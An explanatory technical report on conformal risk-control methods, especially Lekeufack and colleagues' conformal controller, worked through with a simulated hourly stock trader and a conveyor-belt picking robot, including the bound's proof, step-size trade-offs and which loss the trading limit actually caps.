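# Risk-bounded decision rules for automated trading and robot manufacturing

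## Decisions based on fallible predictions

Risk-bounded decision rules are procedures for acting on the output of a fallible predictive model. The user chooses a measure of harm and a limit on it, and the rule adjusts how much risk the system takes to keep the harm under that limit. Most of these rules date from after 2020 and developed from conformal prediction, an older statistical technique. They are attractive mainly because their guarantees do not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model makes the system take too little risk or become unprofitable, but the harm still stays under the limit if the rule's assumptions hold. Those assumptions differ considerably from rule to rule.

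*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) tests one such rule on a simulated stock trader and a simulated factory robot. The trader receives an hourly forecast of a stock's return and then buys the stock, short-sells it or stays out. Short-selling means borrowing a stock, selling it and buying it back later, which earns money if the price has fallen. The robot picks items from a conveyor belt whose speed it can change. A faster belt brings more items within reach, but a larger share of the grasps fail.

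The *loss* is a number, computed after each decision, that measures how badly the decision went. For the trader it is the money lost in that hour. If the program buys and the stock falls by 0.3%, the loss is 0.3%, and if the stock rises or the program stays out, the loss is zero. For the robot it is the share of failed grasps, so 3 failures in 40 attempts make a loss of 0.075. *Risk* is the average or expected loss. Much of the confusion about guarantees comes from mixing up loss and risk. The *target level* ε is the limit that the user sets on the risk. Lekeufack and colleagues set a target of 0.05 for the robot and 25% a year for the trader, or about 0.014% an hour over 1,764 trading hours.

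The *control setting* λ is the single number that the rule adjusts. A larger λ means a bolder decision, although much of the literature uses the opposite convention. For the robot, λ is the belt speed. For the trader, λ controls the width of a *prediction set*, a range of outcomes that should contain the true one with a stated frequency. Here the set is an interval around the program's forecast of the return. The program buys if the whole interval lies above zero, short-sells if it all lies below zero, and otherwise stays out. Raising λ narrows the interval, so the program trades more often. *Coverage* is how often the true return falls inside the interval.

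Conformal prediction produces such intervals with known coverage from any model, however poor. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) opens with the simplest version. Suppose the trader's operator has data from 99 past hours that she did not use to fit the model. She calculates the size of the forecast error in each hour, sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.4 percentage points. If the next forecast is +0.1%, the interval runs from −0.3% to +0.5%. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the old ones, so with probability at least 90% it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error.

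That argument holds for any model, but it assumes *exchangeability*, which means that reordering past and future cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though they are not independent. Market returns often violate the assumption because turbulent hours cluster together, so their order carries information.

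A *distribution shift*, meaning a change in the process that generates the data, also breaks exchangeability. On the factory floor it might be a new supplier or a worn gripper. For markets, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, name new legislation and major world events. They built 90% prediction sets for the daily volatility of single stocks and found that a method with a fixed setting failed to cover Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. (They displayed four stocks out of twelve because the fixed method clearly failed on those four, so this illustrates the problem without measuring how common it is.)

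### Three promises that sound alike

"The risk is at most 5%" can mean at least three things.

It can be a promise about the next decision. An engineer runs some trials, computes a setting $\hat\lambda$ from them and uses it on one more batch, and the claim is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{next}}(\hat\lambda)] \le \varepsilon .$$

The expectation is taken over both the trials and the next batch. If many factories each collected their own trials, chose their own belt speed and picked one further batch, the average loss across the factories would be at most ε. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves this for exchangeable cases and a bounded loss, provided that the most cautious setting keeps every loss at or under the target and that a bolder setting never lowers the loss on any single case. The trader meets the last condition, since a narrower interval can turn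 staying out into a trade but can never turn a purchase into a short sale. The belt may not meet it, because although a faster belt has a higher loss on average, a lucky fast minute can have a lower loss than an unlucky slow one. The same paper shows that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

The high-probability promise concerns the setting that the engineer ends up with:

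$$\mathbb{P}\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $R(\lambda)$ is the expected loss of a setting $\lambda$ over future cases, so the only remaining randomness is in which trials the engineer collected. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least nine factories in ten get a belt speed whose expected failure share is 5% or less, while the rest may exceed that by any amount. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the guarantee fails only with an unlucky calibration set, which has probability at most δ.

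*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides this guarantee through hypothesis testing. The engineer lists candidate settings, tests for each the hypothesis that its risk exceeds ε, and keeps only those for which the data reject that hypothesis strongly enough. In the simplest version, with 20 candidate belt speeds and δ = 0.1, the engineer keeps a speed if its p-value is at most 0.1/20 = 0.005. The method requires independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, but it does not assume that bolder settings are never safer. Sometimes no setting passes, and the engineer is left without a guaranteed one.

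An expected-loss guarantee can hold while many users exceed the limit. Suppose half of all factories see unusually few failures in their trials and choose a speed with an 8% failure rate, while the other half choose one with a 2% rate. The average is 5%, so the guarantee for the next decision holds at ε = 0.05, but half the factories exceed 5% for as long as they keep the setting. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) also objects that the variance across calibration sets can be high, so the bound may not hold for the set a user has.

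*Conformal Risk Control* reports an experiment that calibrated on 1,000 medical images, with a target of at most 10% of polyp pixels missed, and measured the result on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the spread was roughly symmetric, somewhat under half of the splits came out above 10%, though part of the spread is noise from the limited number of test images. For independent cases and losses between 0 and 1, a guarantee that the risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ implies an expected loss of at most ε + δ. An expected loss of at most ε implies much less, only that the chosen setting has at most a 50% chance of having a risk of 2ε or more.

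The long-run promise is about what actually happened:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{C}{T},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Nothing here has to be random. The bound holds for every sequence of events, including one that an adversary picks, because the rule moves λ after each observed loss. The assumptions now concern the machine instead of the data. The loss must be bounded and someone must observe it after each decision. The system must also be *eventually safe*, which means that a cautious enough setting, held for K steps, brings the average loss to the target or below whatever happens. A trader that can stop trading meets this easily.

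Gibbs and Candès had already proved a similar result for coverage. Their rule, *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI), widens the prediction sets after a miss and narrows them after a hit, which keeps the long-run miss rate from ending far above or below the target. Lekeufack and colleagues bound the average loss only from above. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the online guarantee weaker because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. That seems right about what the user gets, since a trader can have a terrible week and still meet the average target, but the guarantee also needs much weaker assumptions about the data.

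With the step size and starting point that Gibbs and Candès used, the gap between ACI's actual and target miss rates after T trading days is at most 181/T. This bound guarantees a gap of no more than one percentage point only after about 18,100 trading days, or some 72 years. On their stock data, ACI did far better than the bound, and its coverage over two-year windows stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if each day had independently had a 90% chance of being covered.

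### Planning against a set, or tuning the decision

One way to turn a prediction into an action is to build a prediction set and choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. If the true value lies in the set, the result is no worse than that worst outcome. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues make the best case for this approach in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025). They prove that no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee when a planner knows only that the set has its stated coverage, meaning the probability that it contains the true value. They also show that prediction sets contain all the information needed to choose actions with a lower bound on the outcome that fails only at a stated rate. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses the related problem of minimising expected loss under the worst distribution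 compatible with the coverage.

The direct method adjusts λ in response to losses rather than coverage. The picking robot needs no prediction set, since the belt speed is both the decision and the control setting. The trader still computes a prediction interval, but the money it loses determines the interval's width.

ACI and the direct rule respond differently when a forecast is wrong but harmless. Suppose the forecast interval runs from +0.1% to +0.5%, the program buys, and the stock rises by 0.9%. ACI counts this as a miss and widens the next interval, so the program trades more cautiously even though it made money. Under the direct rule, the loss is zero and λ goes up slightly.

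Lekeufack and colleagues observed the same thing in a third simulation, in which a robot crosses a plaza among pedestrians recorded on video. When the model mispredicted a pedestrian who was far away and not in the robot's path, ACI enlarged the prediction sets until they blocked the robot. The direct rule, whose loss depended on the distance to the nearest person, kept the robot moving, and it reached the goal in 16 to 20 seconds, compared with 25 to 27 with ACI. With ACI there were collisions at all three step sizes tried, partly because pedestrians ran into the stationary robot. With the direct rule there was one collision, at the smallest of the four step sizes tried. The simulation used a single video with one start and one goal, so it says little about how large the advantage would be elsewhere, but the mechanism is clear enough. The target was an average distance of two metres, so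 even in the collision-free runs the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone.

Kiyani and colleagues fairly object that the direct route searches only a family of decisions fixed in advance and indexed by one number, so it may miss the best decision. Lekeufack and colleagues point out that λ could instead cap a *predicted* loss, and the program could then choose the most useful of any number of decisions under that cap. They don't guarantee how useful the result would be. Another advantage of a prediction set is that several different decisions can share it, whereas a tuned λ works for only one loss. The direct route looks like the more natural fit for a trader or a picking robot, where there is one parameter to tune and the loss arrives soon after each decision, but much less natural for a medical treatment that a doctor chooses once.

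### Where the methods come from

Statisticians were already constructing sets with guaranteed coverage, called tolerance regions, in the 1940s. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which drops the assumption of exchangeability but guarantees coverage only over the long run. In the same year, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, by Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, kept the assumption of independent data but replaced the count of misses with any loss that shrinks as the set grows. *Learn then Test* and *Conformal Risk Control* extended that work to predictions other than sets and to the expected loss on the next case. Lekeufack and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2023 by applying ACI's feedback to the losses of decisions. Much of the work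 since then has dealt with losses that do not rise steadily as decisions become bolder. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the older proof into two steps: a monotonic loss makes the calibration procedure stable, and stability bounds the risk. Other stable procedures can therefore have the same guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), calibrates a system's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, by limiting how far a new policy may depart from an old one that the user knows to be safe.

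## The feedback rule and why its bound holds

The *conformal controller* of Lekeufack and colleagues is a one-line rule. After each decision the program observes the loss and computes the next control setting from the current one:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\varepsilon-\ell_t).$$

Here $t$ counts the decisions, $\lambda_t$ is the setting for decision $t$, $\ell_t$ is the loss that followed, and ε is the target level. The loss must lie between 0 and 1. The *step size* η is a positive number, fixed in advance, that determines how far λ moves after each loss. A loss below the target raises λ, which makes the next decision bolder, and a loss above the target lowers λ.

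For example, a picking robot's belt speed might run from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). The target is 0.05, the step size is 0.1, the starting speed is 0.5, and each step lasts a minute. In the fourth minute, the gripper loses suction and eight grasps in ten fail.

| Minute | Setting λ | Loss | Change, η(ε − loss) | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.00 | +0.005 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.10 | −0.005 | 0.500 |
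| 3 | 0.500 | 0.00 | +0.005 | 0.505 |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.80 | −0.075 | 0.430 |
| 5 | 0.430 | 0.00 | +0.005 | 0.435 |

A perfect minute raises the speed by only 0.005, while the bad minute lowers it by 0.075, so the belt needs 15 perfect minutes to return to its earlier speed. Over those 16 minutes, one with a loss of 0.8 and 15 with no loss, the average loss is 0.8/16 = 0.05, exactly the target. The whole proof depends on the average loss equalling the target when the speed returns to its earlier value. Each step adds ε to a running total and subtracts the loss, and η converts that total into belt speed.

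### The proof

Adding up the first $t$ updates gives

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_1+\eta\Big(t\varepsilon-\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ell_s\Big),$$

and solving for the average loss gives

$$\frac{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_t}{t}=\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_{t+1}}{\eta\,t}.$$

In the table, the setting fell from 0.5 to 0.435 in five steps, so the average loss should be 0.05 + 0.065/(0.1 × 5) = 0.18. This matches the actual average of the five losses.

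The argument so far is only algebra and holds for any losses, but it shows what would have to happen for the rule to fail. For the average loss to exceed the target by one percentage point over 2,000 steps, λ would have to fall by 0.01 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 2. For the average to stay one point above the target forever, λ would have to keep falling forever. The rest of the proof uses the assumption that the system is eventually safe to show that λ cannot fall forever.

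Formally, a system is eventually safe if there are a setting $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, a number of steps $K$ and a loss level $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ such that

$$\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\le\lambda_{\text{safe}}\;\Longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_k\le\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$$

for every possible sequence of inputs and outcomes. The theorem also requires that $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ be no larger than ε. The settings may vary during the K steps as long as they all stay at or below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$. Lekeufack and colleagues allow K to exceed 1 because a moving robot may need several steps to change course, however cautious its instructions. (They state the property for steps 1 to K, but their proof applies it to K consecutive steps anywhere in the run, so it has to hold throughout.)

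When K = 1, a cautious setting works immediately. If λ is at or below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, the next loss is at most ε, so λ cannot fall. If λ is above $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, it can fall by at most η in one step, because the loss is at most 1. So λ never falls below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}-\eta$ unless it starts there.

For larger K, suppose that λ drops below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}-K\eta$ for the first time at step $t$. Since λ falls by at most η per step, all of the K preceding settings must have been below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$. The average loss over those K steps was therefore at most ε, so λ did not fall overall between step $t-K$ and step $t$. But then λ was already below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}-K\eta$ at step $t-K$, which contradicts the assumption that step $t$ was the first time. So λ never drops below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}-K\eta$.

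Putting this lowest possible value into the bookkeeping identity gives the theorem:

$$\frac{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_t}{t}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{t}\qquad\text{for all } t\ge K.$$

The first term in the numerator accounts for a bold starting value, since λ may have to move from $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$. The second accounts for the delay of up to K steps before caution takes effect. The theorem assumes that $\lambda_1$ is at least $\lambda_{\text{safe}}-\eta$, but Lekeufack and colleagues point out that with a more cautious start, the excess over ε still shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

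For the belt, suppose that stopping it is safe at once, so $\lambda_{\text{safe}}=0$ and K = 1. With $\lambda_1=0.5$ and η = 0.1, the numerator is 0.5/0.1 + 1 = 6. After 2,000 steps the average loss is at most 0.05 + 6/2,000, or 5.3%. After 100 steps it is at most 11%. After five steps the bound is 125%, which is uninformative because the average loss can't exceed 100%. Over any number of minutes from the start, the total loss is at most 5% of the minutes plus six, so the robot can exceed its allowance by at most the equivalent of six minutes in which every grasp fails.

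For this guarantee to hold, the stored value of λ must be free to go below the safe setting, even though the belt cannot run slower than stopped. Programmers can easily break the guarantee by accident if they reset λ to 0 whenever it goes negative. Suppose that every grasp fails whenever the belt moves. From a standstill at λ = 0, one loss-free minute raises λ to 0.005, the belt moves slowly, every grasp fails, and the reset puts λ back at 0. The robot then fails every second minute, with an average loss of 50%. Without the reset, the failed minute lowers λ to −0.09, the belt stands still for 19 minutes before it moves again, and the average loss is 5%.

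### Why the cautious setting must always work

Suppose the factory cannot stop the belt, and a worn gripper drops 30% of the items even at the slowest permitted speed. The rule then lowers λ by 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.025 every minute, but the belt cannot slow any further. After 2,000 minutes λ has fallen by 50, and by the identity the average loss is 0.05 + 50/200 = 30%.

The bound covers every sequence of events, so the cautious setting must be safe in every sequence too, not only on average. Suppose the expected failure share at the slowest speed is 3%. If the minutes were independent, long runs of bad ones would be rare, and the average loss would very probably stay near or under the target. But this argument relies on a probability model of the factory, which stops being true when the gripper wears out.

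For prediction sets, the requirement costs nothing in theory, because a set that contains every possible outcome never misses. For physical systems someone has to establish it. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, did so for a robot that moves among pedestrians. Their loss measures how much looser the robot's safety constraint was than the constraint it would have used with perfect knowledge of the pedestrians' movements. They assume an upper limit on the predictor's errors in position and in velocity, and from these limits they calculate a setting strict enough to push the loss below any chosen level in a single step. They also have to assume that the robot always has some motion that satisfies the stricter constraint. In one of their tests this assumption failed at some moments for step sizes above 1. (Whether traders and factories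 really have a safe setting is a separate question from the proof.)

The proof uses neither the forecasts nor any probabilities, so the bound holds even if the model is bad or the data are dependent or shifting. The loss also need not rise steadily with λ. For example, a belt might shake at medium speed, so that more grasps fail there than at high speed. Calibration methods that assume a monotonic loss have trouble with this, but the conformal controller only requires the loss to be well behaved below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$. Throughput may suffer, however, because a belt that starts slowly may slow down each time it reaches the shaky range and never reach a higher speed that works.

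Finally, the environment may react to the decisions. Other traders may notice the program's orders and trade against it, and a faster belt may leave items in worse positions for the next minute. The identity uses the losses that actually occurred, whatever caused them, so the bound still holds as long as no reaction can make the safe setting unsafe.

### Choosing the step size

If the bound were the only concern, a larger η would always be better. In the belt example, the bound after 100 steps is 56% with η = 0.01 (where the numerator is 51), 11% with η = 0.1, and 6.5% with η = 1. After 2,000 steps the bounds are much closer, at about 7.6%, 5.3% and 5.1%.

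The bound does not account for how a large step size affects the robot's work. One minute with a loss of 0.8 lowers λ by 0.0075 with the smallest of these step sizes and by 0.75 with the largest, η = 1, which is enough to stop a belt that was running at half speed. Recovery takes 15 perfect minutes in every case, but with a small step the robot works at nearly its old speed during that time. A large step also raises λ quickly after a few minutes with little loss, so the belt swings between running too fast and stopping.

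Gibbs and Candès describe the same trade-off between adaptability and stability for ACI. They chose a step size of 0.005 for their stock data because it kept the setting fairly steady but still let it follow visible shifts. Much smaller values made the method behave like one with a fixed setting. Under further assumptions, they also derived an error bound that is best when the step size is proportional to the square root of the shift in the ideal setting from one day to the next. This supports the idea that a faster-changing market needs a larger step, but nobody knows the size of those shifts in advance, so the result can't be used directly to choose the step size.

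Huriot and Sibai's tests show that a small step can perform worse in a short run. Their robot crossed a plaza in about nine seconds with a target average loss of −0.25 (their losses run from −0.5 to 0.5, so a negative target asks for extra caution). In one pair of runs, the average loss was −0.205 with η = 0.1 and −0.242 with η = 1. The robot was in collision in six video frames with the smaller step, two with the larger, and 13 when it did not adapt. These results come from one video and a handful of runs, but their direction matches what the formula predicts when there is little time to recover from a bad start.

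*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) reviews several methods for prediction sets that don't require the user to choose a step size η, and adds one based on an algorithm for dividing money between two imaginary stocks. It proves that, for an older method of this kind, the gap between actual and target coverage shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after T steps, up to a logarithmic factor. That is slower than the 1/T rate of a fixed step size, but it doesn't depend on choosing η well. These results concern coverage, and it's unclear how much of them applies to arbitrary losses from decisions.

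### Adaptive conformal inference and regret

ACI was the model for the conformal controller, and its update has the same form:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

The target α is the desired miss rate, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The control setting $\alpha_t$ is the nominal miss rate the program uses to build the next set, so a larger value gives a smaller set. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so these changes cancel out when one forecast in ten misses.

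Applying the conformal controller's theorem to ACI gives a tighter bound than the 181/T of Gibbs and Candès, but it limits only an excess of misses, not a shortfall. The setting starts at 0.1, and a setting below 0 produces a set that cannot miss, so the numerator is 0.1/0.005 + 1 = 21. After 2,100 trading days, the average miss rate therefore cannot exceed its target by more than one percentage point. That is a little over eight years, instead of 72.

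ACI has a two-sided guarantee because its setting also has a ceiling. Above 1 the prediction set is empty, a miss is certain, and the setting comes back down. A trading program has no such ceiling. If a bold program happens to lose nothing for months, λ simply keeps rising, and this is why Lekeufack and colleagues can bound the average loss only from above. (It also weakens any claim about losses within a shorter period.)

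*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) came between the two and introduced Rolling Risk Control. This method applies the same kind of feedback to losses other than whether a prediction set misses the true value, but it still adjusts prediction sets, whereas the conformal controller can adjust a belt speed directly.

The theorem also resembles results from *online learning*, the study of algorithms that make repeated choices on data that may be adversarial. These algorithms are usually judged by *regret*, their total loss minus the total loss of the best single setting in hindsight. Regret bounds and the conformal controller's bound both apply to the losses that actually occurred and need no probability model, but they limit different quantities. For a trader whose loss is the money lost in each hour, the best fixed setting in hindsight is never to trade, with a total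 loss of zero. An algorithm with small regret on that loss would have to stop losing money almost entirely. A conformal controller that uses its full allowance is designed to keep losing about ε per step, so its regret keeps growing at that rate.

For prediction sets, ACI is a form of *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves a number a small step down the slope of a loss function. Here the loss is the *pinball loss*, a V-shaped penalty with unequal arms that is smallest on average at the desired quantile. Its slope takes one value after a hit and another after a miss, so an average slope of zero means the miss rate is on target.

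The standard regret bounds for gradient descent do not imply ACI's coverage. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, give a counterexample. The threshold needed to cover the outcome alternates between 0.5 and 1, and an algorithm that should cover half the outcomes alternates between 0.4 and 0.9. The algorithm is always 0.1 short, so it never covers an outcome. It still has no regret, because the best fixed threshold is off by 0.25 on average.

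Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, show that the converse also fails. A sequence that jumps back and forth across the best value can have slopes that average to zero while its loss stays high. They study the zero-average-slope property in its own right and derive it by summing the updates, as Lekeufack and colleagues do. Their analogue of an eventually safe system is a loss whose slope always pushes the setting back once it has gone too far. They also find that with two or more control settings instead of one, a comparably weak push can let the settings spiral outwards, and the guaranteed rate drops from 1/T to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

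Liu and colleagues restore the link between regret and coverage by using a stricter quantity, *linearized regret*, which replaces each loss function with its tangent line at the algorithm's current choice. Any algorithm that keeps linearized regret small enough also attains the target coverage. I still don't expect the conformal controller's bound to follow from regret theory, because Lekeufack and colleagues note that for general decision rules the update usually cannot be written as gradient descent on any explicit loss function.

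### No guarantee of profit or throughput

The theorem limits one chosen loss and, as Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge, does not guarantee any amount of money earned or number of items picked. The rule raises λ whenever losses stay under the target, which makes decisions bolder but not necessarily more profitable. Even a program with worthless forecasts will trade more and more until it loses money at the permitted rate.

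The bound also does not cover other kinds of harm. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* reports a test on image depth prediction. When the method controlled only the loss for the whole image, coverage at the centre fell below 60% in 17% of time steps. Adding a second control for the centre lowered this failure rate to 9.9%.

Huriot and Sibai tested five targets in another pedestrian scene, and the average loss was within about 0.014 of the target each time. With targets of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the robot was in collision in 0, 0, 4, 0 and 18 frames. With the same predictor but no adaptation, it was in collision in 14 frames, fewer than with the loosest target, even though the controller met that target almost exactly.

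A separate line of work in online learning seeks high reward while meeting a constraint. *Efficient Constrained Regret Minimization* (2012) proposes algorithms whose reward approaches that of the best fixed action while the average violation of an added constraint shrinks towards zero. A trader who wants a guarantee about returns as well as losses needs a result of this kind, along with any further assumptions it requires.

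## Which loss is bounded in the simulated stock trader

The trader's limit of 25% a year applies to the *gross loss*, which is the sum of all losing trades without subtracting gains from winning trades, not to the account's overall loss. A program can stay within this limit and still lose money year after year. An investor who simply holds the simulated stock usually makes money but exceeds the limit many times over.

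### The experiment

Lekeufack and colleagues simulated five years of hourly trading 100 times, with 252 trading days of seven hours in each year. The returns come from *geometric Brownian motion*, a textbook model of stock prices in which each percentage change is random and independent of earlier ones. Each hour's return is a small constant plus a draw from a normal distribution:

$$r_t=\mu\Delta+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}\,Z_t,\qquad \Delta=\tfrac{1}{1764}.$$

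Here μ is the drift, or average return per year, σ is the *volatility*, or standard deviation of a year's return, and $Z_t$ is a standard normal draw. The drift is 8% and the volatility is 20%, roughly the historical values for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Drift grows in proportion to time, but volatility grows only with its square root, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. An hour therefore has a drift of 8%/1,764 = 0.0045% and a volatility of 20%/√1,764 = 0.476%, which is about 100 times as large.

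Before each hour, the program receives a forecast that has the same drift and volatility as the returns. The correlation with the returns is 0.1 for good forecasts and −0.05 for bad ones. Good forecasts predict the direction of the return correctly in about 53% of hours, and bad ones in about 48%.

The program trades only when the interval around its forecast lies wholly on one side of zero. The interval extends $\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}\,z_{1-\lambda/2}$ to each side, where $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution. At λ = 0.1 this distance is 1.645 × 0.476% = 0.78%, so the program trades only when it forecasts a larger rise or fall, which happens in about 10% of hours. In this set-up, λ is almost exactly the fraction of hours in which the program trades. At λ = 1 the interval shrinks to a point and the program always trades.

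As a formula, the money lost in an hour is

$$\ell_t=\max(0,\,-u_t r_t),$$

where $u_t$ is 1 for a purchase, −1 for a short sale and 0 for staying out. There are no trading costs, and the simulation cuts off very large losses to keep the loss bounded.

Lekeufack and colleagues compared the conformal controller with three other strategies. Greedy trading buys on every positive forecast and short-sells on every negative one. Buy-and-hold keeps the stock throughout, regardless of the forecasts. The third strategy uses the same intervals as the controller, except that ACI sets their width to target 90% coverage.

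The controller kept its losses at the limit with both good and bad forecasts. With good forecasts, only greedy trading, whose losses went far over the limit, earned a higher return. With bad forecasts, greedy trading lost heavily, while the controller stayed within its limit but did not earn the best return. ACI kept its losses well below the limit and gained little from the good forecasts.

The paper shows these results as plots, but the simulation is simple enough to work out by hand. The figures in the following table and all the calculations after it are this report's own, not published results. They assume that each rule has settled at a constant setting, where the controller's average loss equals its target and ACI's coverage is 90%.

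| Strategy | Forecasts | Hours traded | Gross loss per year | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | good | 100% | 302% | +67% |
| Controller | good | 10% | 25% | +17% |
| ACI | good | 2.7% | 6% | +6% |
| Greedy | bad | 100% | 352% | −33% |
| Controller | bad | 6.5% | 25% | −6% |
| ACI | bad | 1.7% | 7% | −2% |
| Buy-and-hold | ignored | 100% | 331% | +8% |

The percentages are relative to a fixed stake that the program commits anew each hour, and they add up without compounding. A gross loss of 331% is possible because gains in winning hours replenish the account.

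With bad forecasts, the controller meets its limit exactly and loses 6% of the stake a year, or about 30% over five years. Greedy trading with good forecasts breaches the same limit twelvefold and earns 67% a year. (A return of more than three times the volatility is also a sign that a correlation of 0.1 in every single hour is a generous assumption.)

The table also shows how cautious ACI is. This is because the forecasts vary as much as the returns but are only weakly related to them, so a forecast of +1% goes with an average return of only about +0.1%. The forecast errors, which have a standard deviation of 0.64%, are therefore typically larger than the returns. An interval that covers 90% of the returns has to extend 1.05% to each side, and few forecasts are that large. ACI would presumably look less cautious with forecasts on a realistic scale.

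### What a 25% limit allows

A trader without skill makes forecasts that are unrelated to the returns. Her result in each hour she trades is a normal draw with a standard deviation of 0.476%. If wins count as zero, her average loss is 0.399 times that, or 0.19%. If she traded all 1,764 hours in a year, her gross loss would be about 335% of capital. A limit of 25% therefore allows her to trade in 25/335 = 7.5% of hours, which is about 132 hours a year, or between two and three a week.

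The allowance grows by 0.0142% every hour, whether or not the system trades. An hour of trading uses about 13 hours' worth of allowance on average. Half of those trading hours are profitable and use none, so the average loss in a losing hour is 0.38%, which uses about 27 hours' worth of allowance, or nearly four trading days.

The controller reaches the 7.5% without being given the volatility. When λ is above 0.075, the average loss of λ × 0.19% exceeds 0.0142% and λ drifts down, and when λ is below 0.075, it drifts up.

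Forecasting skill affects the gross loss less than one might expect. Good forecasts reduce the average gross loss per traded hour to about 0.14%, and bad ones raise it to about 0.22%, so the controller trades in 10% of hours with good forecasts and 6.5% with bad ones. It therefore treats a program that makes 17% a year fairly similarly to one that loses 6%, because even a good hourly trader loses on nearly half of her trades, and the gross loss excludes her gains on the others.

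The theorem also allows some loss on top of the 25%, and in trading this extra can be large. Suppose the loss in any hour is at most 2% of capital and λ = 0 means no trading. The theorem's argument then gives

$$\text{gross loss over } T \text{ hours}\;\le\;\varepsilon T+\frac{\lambda_1}{\eta}+2\%.$$

With λ starting at 0.1 and a step size of 1, the bound for the first year is 25% + 10% + 2% = 37%. If the trader starts out greedy, at λ = 1, the bound rises to 127%. Increasing the step size to 10 lowers the 37% bound to 28%, but then one average losing hour reduces λ by about 0.037, half the level at which an unskilled trader settles. Lekeufack and colleagues do not state the step size or cut-off they used for trading, so it's impossible to tell how much of this extra allowance their trader had.

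### One week of trades under five measures

Investors have several other measures of a bad result. *Net loss* is total losses minus total gains at the end of trading. *Drawdown* is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. *Value-at-risk* (VaR) is a loss level that a trader should exceed only with a stated frequency, such as one day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is an *exceedance*.

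In a hypothetical week, two programs each make at most one trade a day, and both have a daily VaR of 0.45%. A week has 35 trading hours, so the allowance is about 0.50%.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.20% | +0.60% |
| Tuesday | +0.05% | −0.50% |
| Wednesday | −0.15% | +0.70% |
| Thursday | no trade | −0.40% |
| Friday | −0.05% | +0.40% |
| **Gross loss** | 0.40% | 0.90% |
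| **Net result** | −0.35% | +0.80% |
| **Largest drawdown** | 0.35% | 0.50% |
| **Standard deviation of daily results** | 0.10% | 0.57% |
| **VaR exceedances** | 0 | 1 |

Program A stays within its allowance but loses money, while Program B uses nearly twice its allowance and ends the week up 0.80%. A controller would make B trade less from then on, even though B is the one worth running. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since one lucky week proves little and B's results vary much more, but it follows from the chosen loss, not from any judgement about profit.

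Drawdown depends on the order of the trades, but gross loss does not. If Program B's two losing days had followed its two best days, its account would have fallen 0.90% from its peak instead of 0.50%, with the same gross loss and net result.

With a fixed stake, the net loss over any period is never larger than the largest drawdown, which is never larger than the gross loss. A limit on the gross loss therefore also limits the other two, which is the best argument for using it. But the allowed loss grows over time and reaches 125% of the stake after five years, so the guarantee alone would not prevent a trader from losing the whole stake in four years. Losses in the simulation never get that large, because even the bad forecasts are wrong only slightly more often than they are right.

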